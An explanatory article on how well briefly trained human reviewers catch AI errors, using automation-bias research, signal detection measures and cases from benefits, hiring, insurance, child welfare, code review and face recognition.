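# Briefly trained human reviewers of AI decisions: what they catch, why organisations rely on them, and who answers for mistakes

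## What does a reviewer of AI decisions do?

Many organisations let an AI system decide or recommend, then have a reviewer check the result. The reviewer can accept, change or reject it, and the stage where this happens is called the review step. Reviewers work on credit applications, job applications, medical images and claims for public benefits, often after only a few minutes or hours of preparation. Their work is part of human oversight, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers: some people correct single outputs, others watch for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the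 system, and compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts. A reviewer deals mostly with single outputs but may also report a pattern to colleagues who can fix its cause.

In an invented example, a benefits office receives about 1,000 claims for income support a month. An AI system reads each claim and its supporting documents, then recommends granting or refusing it, with a line of reasons. A clerk opens the claim, sees the recommendation at the top of the screen, and approves or changes it. The office sends no payment or refusal letter until the clerk has done this. The clerk is new to benefits work and has had a half-day briefing that outlined the rules, introduced the screen, and included a reminder that a human makes the final decision.

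The system is usually right, but it mishandles one-off payments, which nobody mentioned at the briefing. When a claimant's last payslip includes one, such as holiday pay owed at the end of a job, the system counts it as regular income and recommends refusal. It also marks out-of-date documents in red, but occasionally misses one.

### Where the review step sits

In this office the review step comes before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, because the process cannot produce a result without the human's contribution. With what they call a switch, the process runs by itself, but a person can stop or alter it. If the office sent its letters automatically at five o'clock unless a clerk objected, the clerk would have a switch. On a busy day, a decision that no clerk had time to read would then go out anyway, whereas a gate would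 hold it back. The office could also hold a whole day's decisions until someone had checked the batch. That still counts as review before effect on Baum and Laux's account, because their test is whether the reviewer can step in before the decision takes effect, however long that takes.

A gate guarantees that a person acts. It doesn't guarantee that the person thinks, and Baum and Laux are blunt that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, has not become an overseer by clicking. (The law has its own tests of when human involvement counts.)

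When there are too many cases to review them all, offices can also have reviewers check a sample after the decisions have taken effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the drawbacks in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). By the time a reviewer opens the file, a refused claimant may already have gone without money, and claimants outside the sample get no check. Sampling works even less well when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain two or three errors on average.

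Sampling is better suited to finding a recurring fault. Three or four refusals involving holiday pay might be enough to make a reviewer suspicious. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to update the system and train staff. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who reviewed logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers, long after the students had read them.

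The remaining place for a reviewer is on appeal, where the claimant in effect chooses which cases a person looks at. This helps because the claimant knows that the holiday pay was a one-off and can say so. But it leaves out everyone who doesn't know how to appeal or gives up, and hardly anyone appeals against money granted by mistake.

An appeal doesn't always mean that a person decides the case afresh, either. Nevada's employment agency planned to have an AI tool run by Google write the rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The referee, a state employee who hears the case, must sign off each ruling. Officials said the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, and a spokesperson said the human check would take another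 10 to 30 minutes. The contract required a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers. At that minimum, one ruling in ten would be wrong when it reached the referee, and correcting it would depend on the referee noticing the error. The referee has at least heard the evidence and testimony in person, unlike the clerk in the benefits office.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Half a day of training can cover quite different things. One is knowledge of the subject, so that reviewers know what a right answer looks like. In the benefits office, that means knowing which income counts and over what period. In IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, Shawn Spooner, technology chief of the outdoor-advertising company Billups, gave the example of an AI tool that makes a billboard mock-up for Nike and puts it in a non-sporting setting. People who know the client can see that this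 is wrong, even though the tool can't detect it.

Knowing the subject is different from knowing where a particular system fails. An experienced benefits officer could know the income rules by heart and still have no reason to look closely at the last payslip. Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told IT Brew that a reviewer has to understand where a tool is likely to misfire and needs the means to inspect how it reached a result. The EDPS also wants training to include sample cases where the system's recommendation was wrong. Training on one system, with examples of where it succeeds and fails, is called onboarding. AI literacy training is more general and covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. The clerk would learn from it that AI systems make mistakes, but would learn nothing about holiday pay.

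The clerk also needs to know that changing a recommendation is allowed, on what grounds, and what happens afterwards. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the formal power to override it. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. No briefing for advisers could have fixed the problem with managers. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, and teaching people that they have authority is pointless if their authority is of this kind.

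Research also treats training, expertise and authority as separate. Sterz and colleagues list a reviewer's training and their expertise in the field as separate influences on whether oversight works, and Gaube and colleagues include both authority and relevant skill among the things that enable a person to intervene. Neither group thinks knowledge is enough. A reviewer must also be able to pay attention and want to do the job properly, and both depend on working conditions at least as much as on training.

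Brief training means preparation for the review task, from written instructions alone to about 20 hours of teaching. The upper limit is a convention, and the EDPS's list of what training should contain gives no number of hours. The clerk's half day is well within this range, as is a hospital consultant's twenty-minute introduction to a new scan-reading tool. The consultant has years of skill in the subject but, when it comes to that tool's failures, is a briefly trained reviewer like the clerk.

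### Two ways of leaning on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Researchers usually cite the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied automation in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

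The tendency causes two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, as when the clerk approves the refusal of a claimant whose only recent income was holiday pay. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the clerk who has come to rely on red marks overlooks an out-of-date document that has none.

Skitka's *Automation* reports an early experiment for NASA in which 80 students carried out a simulated flying task. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average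 of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

The students followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three, even though they underestimated its reliability. Asked afterwards, they put it at around 82 percent, when it was really 94. Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (about 89, against 84 without it). Their training consisted of only spoken instructions and two five-minute practice runs.

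Prescribing medicine on a computer is closer to a clerk's work of reading payslips than the students' task with a joystick and four gauges, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found much the same pattern. Correct alerts from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7 percent more prescribing errors than people working without it. A review of the older research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in both novices and experts, so expertise does not fully protect against it.

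Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Both terms describe outcomes, so a reviewer can over-rely without automation bias. For example, a clerk might read every payslip carefully but misunderstand the rule on holiday pay, and so approve the AI's wrongful refusal. Teaching the rule would help that clerk, but not one who already knew it and didn't look at the payslips.

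Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a clerk who approves a refusal might have refused the claim anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. In 20 of them, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise it, so researchers could tell whether the advice changed the decision. The benefits office has no record of what its clerk would have decided alone, because the clerk sees the recommendation before forming a view.

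### Three rates

Suppose an expert re-examines 1,000 of the office's claims and finds that the AI's recommendation was wrong in 50 of them.

| | Clerk changed it | Clerk approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation was wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| AI's recommendation was right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. The clerk rejects or corrects 30 of the wrong ones, but also rejects or changes 95 of the right ones. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 95 of 950, or 10%. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, here 125 of 1,000, or 12.5%. Approving the other 20 wrong recommendations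 is over-reliance, and changing the 95 right ones is under-reliance.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a clerk who reversed every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat checking as a problem of signal detection. Researchers in that field distinguish between sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone tells one kind of case from another, and criterion (c), which is how far they lean towards one answer when unsure.

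With a false alarm rate of 10%, the clerk introduces more errors than they correct. A claim is either granted or refused, so every change to a right recommendation produces a wrong decision. The office would have made 50 wrong decisions without the clerk, but with the clerk it makes 115, made up of the 20 that the clerk missed and 95 new ones. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, this clerk's false alarm rate would have to be below about 3% for the review to reduce the number of errors. This count gives every error equal weight, though wrongly refusing a person with no other income may be far worse than wrongly paying a claim. If the clerk can send doubtful claims to a senior colleague, a false alarm takes up time but may do no other harm.

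The override rate does not show whether a reviewer changed the right recommendations. A clerk who changed 125 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would catch about six of the 50 errors, while another who changed 125 might catch all 50. Both would have an override rate of 12.5%. Raees and Papangelis criticise two common measures in the experiments for the same reason. Measuring how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer, does not show whether they were right to do so.

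The override rate is still the figure an office is most likely to have, because it can count changes from its own logs, while the other two rates require finding out which decisions were wrong. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers would override about 5% of recommendations if the system erred in one case in twenty and they caught every error, but also if they changed a few cases more or less at random and approved the rest without reading them.

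## How do organisations come to rely on briefly trained reviewers?

The benefits office can come to trust its AI system completely without anyone having checked whether the clerk catches errors. This tends to happen in stages. A legislator or a worried manager insists that a machine must not refuse people money on its own, so the office adds a review step. At first the system handles one simple kind of claim, ten or so a day, and the clerk reads every file. This goes well, so the office sends the system more claims, but it doesn't hire more clerks because it bought the system to save staff time. By the time there are fifty claims a day, the clerk reviews each one quickly. The office logs each approval with a name and a time, and tells its auditors that a trained member of staff approved every decision. After a year, a manager sees that clerks change one recommendation in a hundred and concludes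 that the system is right 99% of the time.

Each stage before the manager's conclusion is reasonable on its own, but the conclusion doesn't follow. No single case documents the whole sequence. There is good evidence on why organisations add a reviewer and what happens when volume grows, but less on what managers conclude from their logs, since they seldom publish their reasoning.

### The demand for a person

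*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for a human role when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven require the human's part to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

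Laws that restrict solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to add a person, and Green points out that almost any person satisfies the letter of these laws. (The test in UK law is now whether the person's involvement is meaningful.) The cheapest way to comply is to have someone with little training click "approve".

Public worry can have the same effect without any law. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores the risk to children named in calls to its child-welfare hotline. Critics feared that the score would decide which families the county investigated. The county replied that supervisors had full discretion, and that it expected few if any unintended harms because workers were willing to use their own judgement. The maker of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and told agencies to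 encourage staff to override it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected. In all these cases, the reviewer's judgement is part of the argument for using the system, so the argument is weaker if that judgement is poor.

### Green's argument and its limits

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, an ability that research has failed to find. People follow wrong advice, and when they depart from an algorithm they often pick the wrong cases. For example, judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in jail. Telling officials that they may override a system therefore gives them a power they already had and tend to use badly.

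Green also argues that the reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If they may not change any, there is no reason to consult them. He argues similarly that if an agency distrusts a system enough to expect staff to override it often, it should improve the system or stop using it.

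Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system. The benefits office, for example, would have to test its clerk before sending the first letter. This is a modest demand, but hardly any of the organisations discussed here seem to have met it.

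Green's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He is sceptical partly because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people, so the reviewer has to check the work of a better forecaster. That is a serious problem for a judge predicting who will reoffend, but much less of one for a clerk with a payslip, who can find the right answer in the file without predicting anything. Green also asks whether people can oversee algorithms *reliably*, but an office could reasonably accept less. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors and raises almost no false alarms leaves fewer wrong decisions than no reviewer, provided that nobody treats the result as error-free.

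In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person in an automated process can have jobs other than correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating the claimant with some dignity or slowing things down. A reviewer who is poor at catching errors might still do those jobs well, so Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to specify which job the reviewer is meant to do. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify an organisation citing the reviewer as proof of accuracy.

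Green concedes that the potential benefit of better design and training is an open empirical question, and he mentions the one prominent field study with contrary evidence, from Allegheny County's hotline. He thinks that even if reviewers improved, policies of this kind would still shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.

### Reviewing before training

Organisations can use a review step for years before they require reviewers to be trained for it, as US federal police agencies did. These agencies use face recognition services that search billions of photographs for possible matches to a crime-scene image. An investigator then judges whether a match is worth pursuing.

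The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed seven agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security that used facial recognition services. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports that all seven began using them without requiring staff to train in face recognition, and that only two required it by April 2023. The agencies that had data reported about 60,000 searches before they introduced a requirement. The agencies accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, and GAO repeated its findings to Congress in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

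GAO's count concerns training and doesn't show how many of those searches led investigators to the wrong person. Research cited by Green gives some reason to worry that some did. It found that London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. An investigator with no training in the tool has little to correct that overconfidence. Still, the agencies had a human in the process from the first search, so they could truthfully say that a person checked the matches.

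### More cases for the same reviewers

A review step that works for ten cases a day may not work for a thousand. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on talks with over 30 employers about automated hiring tools. Many of the tools score each candidate's suitability. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who went through.

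The evidence the regulator saw suggested otherwise. Its chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager knows from training that every candidate should be reviewed. The manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO's view is that this manager has rubber-stamped the rejections, even though all the candidates' answers were available to read.

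The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending three minutes on each would take 500 hours. At least 9,900 applicants won't get a job, so a manager short of time will naturally spend it choosing among those most likely to be hired. Low-scoring applications therefore get the least review, even though that is where a wrong score harms the candidate most. An interview will probably reveal a score that was too high, but a score that was too low ends the application, and the company never learns of the mistake.

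These employers volunteered, so they may be better or worse than average. The regulator neither audited them nor studied what happened to applicants. It also cites a separate survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely, so some organisations no longer claim that a person is involved.

Software companies keep better records of this process, because their tools store every review. A programmer who wants to change a company's code submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before the change goes in. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company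 labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

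The share of all pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about half, but among those that a person reviewed, it rose from a little over half to about seven in ten. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the log entry is the same either way.

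None of this showed up in the company's measure of success, which counted merged pull requests. The merge rate hardly moved, but He and colleagues warn that it is a poor measure of quality once reviews become more lenient. They have better evidence from what happened after the merges. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company may have cut back on reviews that weren't finding much. He and colleagues rule out a sudden drop in quality, but they leave open the possibility of problems that take longer than a few months to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

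The company is anonymous, had an unusually large budget for AI tools, and chose to send much of the work to automated reviewers, so it may be an extreme case. The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects in AI research and development and found that people reviewed roughly 80% of pull requests without detectable AI involvement throughout the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Human review fell much more clearly among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, from about half of their pull requests in early 2024 to fewer than 30% later.

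*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that outsiders to a project who used AI got less feedback on their pull requests than long-standing contributors who used it, though one might expect projects to watch outsiders most closely. Of 13,618 merged pull requests that outsiders had produced with AI, 11,817 had no feedback from anyone but the contributor, and they were merged after an average of about four hours. One innocent explanation is that outsiders mostly used AI for easy jobs.

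The engineers in these studies are skilled at the work they review, and so were the doctors in the best-known American case. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the health insurer Cigna used to check whether the procedure on a claim and the patient's diagnosis were on a list of approved pairs. If they weren't, the system set the claim aside for refusal, and a company doctor signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that they clicked and submitted without opening the patient's file.

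Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-sorting tool that used no AI and sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody went without care because the check came after treatment. Those answers are relevant to how much harm the refusals did, but they don't explain what a doctor could assess in 1.2 seconds. If the sorting was so simple that there was nothing to assess, the doctor's signature added nothing to it.

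### Why few overrides prove little

An organisation that has been through all this will have a long log of approvals and a low override rate. Three quantities that the log doesn't contain determine that rate: the AI's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate k and the reviewer's false alarm rate f. A share e of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer changes a share k of those. The rest, 1 − e, is right, and the reviewer changes a share f of those. The override rate o is the sum:

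o = e·k + (1 − e)·f

Since the second part can't be less than zero, e·k can't exceed o. Dividing by e gives a ceiling on the catch rate:

k ≤ o/e

The manager who concluded from "clerks change 1%" that "the system is right 99% of the time" was assuming that clerks catch every error (k = 100%) and never change a correct decision (f = 0). The override rate can't be used to measure the AI's accuracy if nobody has measured the clerks' catch rate.

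Early statistics on the Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories showed staff overriding its result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. Nobody seems to know how often the algorithm was wrong, and it isn't obvious what would count as wrong for a category such as "far from the labour market". The maximum share of errors that staff could have caught therefore depends on the error rate one assumes.

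| Assumed share of wrong categories | Most that staff can have caught, at an override rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% | all of them |
| 2% | half |
| 5% | one in five |
| 10% | one in ten |
| 20% | one in twenty |

If 5% of the categories were wrong, staff let through at least four in five of those errors. This assumes that every override was justified. If staff also changed just 0.5% of the correct categories, they caught about 10% of the wrong ones. If they chose which cases to override at random, they caught 1%.

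In the top row, where the algorithm is wrong only once in a hundred times, the same statistics are compatible with advisers who caught every error. A low override rate does mean that reviewers rarely change correct decisions. At a 5% error rate, Polish staff can't have changed more than about 1% of the correct categories. A high override rate is even less informative about the catch rate. The clerk in the invented example changed 12.5% of recommendations when 5% were wrong, so the formula gives a ceiling of 250%, which doesn't rule out any catch rate.

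In an official evaluation in Poland, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change, which doesn't suggest that staff left the categories alone because they thought them right. AlgorithmWatch, like the EDPS, attributes the few overrides to lack of time and fear of supervisors. Some disagreement may also be missing from the log of overrides. Staff had to fit each person's account of what kept them out of work into one of 22 set answers, so an adviser who wanted a different category could have picked a different answer.

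The labour ministry had meant the tool to be advisory but also wanted more uniform decisions across the country. These aims conflicted, because every override makes the results less uniform. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap the tool.

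Regulators have sometimes drawn the opposite conclusion from the same statistic. Green notes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewers agree with the system too often. It is reasonable to be suspicious of frequent agreement, but this inference is no sounder than the manager's, because careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also nearly always agree with it. If an office set its clerks a quota of overrides, they would soon meet it, but they might not catch any more errors.

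### When a sample replaces the review

An organisation could avoid the manager's mistake by having experts carefully check a random sample of the AI's decisions to measure its error rate directly. This is good practice, but the organisation may then wrongly decide that individual cases no longer need much scrutiny.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army approved large-scale use of the system early in the war, after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were correct. Some said that from then on an officer might spend around 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

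The army denied this, saying that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Outsiders can't check which account is correct.

If the officers' account is right, the sample put the error rate for the whole list at around one in ten but could not show which cases were wrong. Only a review of each case could do that, and a check on whether the person is male would miss every man whom the system had marked wrongly. In the formula's terms, the army would have had a decent estimate of e and used it as a reason to let k fall towards zero. The same thing could happen in the benefits office, with less terrible results. If an audit finds that 95% of recommendations are right, the clerk may stop opening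 the files that would show which 5% are wrong.

### The call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The main evidence that reviewers can do better than this comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova could study it because of a software fault (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" each report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. From August 2016 the county's tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled a case a mandatory screen-in if the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

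For some time the tool calculated certain inputs wrongly. Database queries returned zeros in place of information such as a record of earlier contact with the authorities. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with those the workers had seen. These errors occurred in real cases, where no ethics board would have let the researchers plant them.

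Workers did take notice of the tool. They screened in 71% of the cases it labelled mandatory, up from 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory before it was introduced. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they generally screened in around 30% of cases, but almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher. They seem to have been right, since investigators later offered services to more than half of the screened-in families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

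Workers did less well when the score was too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not screening the case in, in 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake and 34% of all the cases that carried it. That is a modest difference, and many of the labels they overrode had been calculated properly. It isn't quite fair to call those overrides false alarms, since workers are supposed to weigh things that the score leaves out, such as what the caller has just told them. Because the score leaves these things out, it could still be wrong about a family when the tool worked properly. An "error" in this study is only a departure from what the tool should have displayed.

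These workers had advantages that the Polish advisers and the hiring managers lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important was having information about the case that didn't come from the score. Workers heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which were not affected by the fault that had spoiled the score's inputs. A worker who saw a low score next to a long history of reports had a reason to doubt the score. Workers also had time to look, and they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

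The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, because every worker had all of them. The other cases offer a little evidence about which ones matter. The hiring managers had the candidates' answers but too many candidates to review, so access to the facts isn't enough without time. Cigna's doctors knew far more medicine than their task required, but by ProPublica's account they didn't open the file. Polish advisers met the job seekers in person and had the formal power to disagree, but they were short of time and afraid of their supervisors. In Allegheny County, overriding the strongest label also required a supervisor's signature, yet about a third of those labels were overridden, so supervisors there must have been willing to sign.

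It may also matter that the tool usually displayed a number and left the decision to the worker, whereas the benefits clerk starts from a recommendation and can agree with it in one click.

The workers corrected many individual scores, apparently without anyone realising that the tool had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, though they might equally have trusted this summary of the inputs and stopped consulting the records.

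The researchers also wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since they would never have made these decisions without a score. The benefits clerk is in that position, with half a day's briefing and no experience of deciding claims alone.

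## Can untrained people catch an AI's errors?

On some tasks, untrained people can catch most of an AI's errors. But they may also reject so many of its correct outputs that the organisation makes more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone. The most detailed recent evidence comes from face recognition, which US federal police agencies used for years without requiring training.

### A test with 801 volunteers

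In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 volunteers instructions but no training. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs on a tablet, choosing one of seven answers that ranged from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same, with "I am not sure" in the middle. Most finished within ten minutes.

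The pairs came from four commercial algorithms. A face recognition algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold the operator sets. The researchers used three security settings. At the lowest setting, an algorithm wrongly reports a match for one in 1,000 pairs of different people, at the middle setting for one in 10,000, and at the highest for one in 100,000. From about nine million comparisons, the researchers picked false matches that would pass one setting but fail the next one up. Each volunteer saw three false matches for each setting and three true matches, all from the same algorithm.

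The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest setting and 21% at the highest, so their catch rate fell from about 91% to 79%. The paper's claim that detection rates "dropped by more than half" doesn't fit these figures, although the share of false matches that the volunteers missed did more than double. They did much worse with true matches, wrongly rejecting 33% of them as false alarms.

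A high threshold removes the false matches between people who look only vaguely alike and leaves the near-doubles, which are harder for people too. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of the false matches that remain, and Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in high-security work. But by their figures, far fewer errors get past both the algorithm and the reviewer at a strict setting. In a million comparisons between different people, an algorithm at the lowest setting would report 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept nearly 90 of them. At the highest setting it would report ten, and they would accept two or three.

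The warning makes more sense for police searches, which compare one face with a whole database. Even an algorithm that makes only one false match per million comparisons would produce about ten in a search of ten million photographs, all of them close lookalikes.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. At the highest setting, the published figures imply a catch rate of about 71% for one algorithm and about 83% for two others, although all four are similarly accurate. An agency that compares products only on accuracy could therefore buy one whose mistakes are harder for its staff to spot. But each rate is based on just three pairs of faces, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the difference.

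The test was harder than ordinary work in some ways, because the researchers chose the most similar false matches at each setting and the least similar true matches that passed the highest threshold. Volunteers would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds on typical pairs. Counting "not sure" as "different" raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The mix of cases may have raised both rates too, because nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, whereas nearly all the matches a good algorithm reports are true.

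In other ways the test was easier. The photographs were of passport quality, unlike most crime scene images, and the volunteers didn't see the algorithm's verdict, which might have swayed them. In everyday use, the false alarm rate is probably below 33%, but the catch rate could be higher or lower than in the test.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to spot errors from their readiness to reject outputs. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects an output if the impression is stronger than a cut-off.

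Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average impression from right ones. Criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the reviewer's cut-off. Both are in standard deviations. The standard formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, need only the catch rate k and the false alarm rate f:

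d′ = z(k) − z(f)

c = −[z(k) + z(f)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive c means they lean towards approving, and a negative c means they lean towards rejecting.

For the face reviewers at the highest setting, k is 0.79 and f is 0.33. The corresponding values of z are 0.81 and −0.44.

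d′ = 0.81 − (−0.44) = 1.25

c = −(0.81 − 0.44) / 2 ≈ −0.18

The paper gives d′ as 1.24, a small difference due to rounding. It gives c as +0.18 because it treats "same person" as the answer to be detected, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Under either convention, the volunteers leaned towards answering "different people".

| Security setting | False matches accepted | d′ | Lean towards "different" (size of c) |
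|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Highest | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The drop in d′ at the highest setting is too large to be chance, but the difference between the lowest and middle settings might be chance. These figures are for the whole group because, with only three pairs per setting, many volunteers got all or none right, and z has no finite value for 0% or 100%. So the figures don't show whether most volunteers were mediocre or some were very good and others very poor.

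The benefits clerk in the invented example, who caught 60% of errors and had a false alarm rate of 10%, has a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. The d′ is within the face reviewers' range, and the positive c means the clerk leans towards approving. If a stern memo removed that leaning, the clerk would catch about 78% of errors, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 22%. The clerk would seem more vigilant but would be no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

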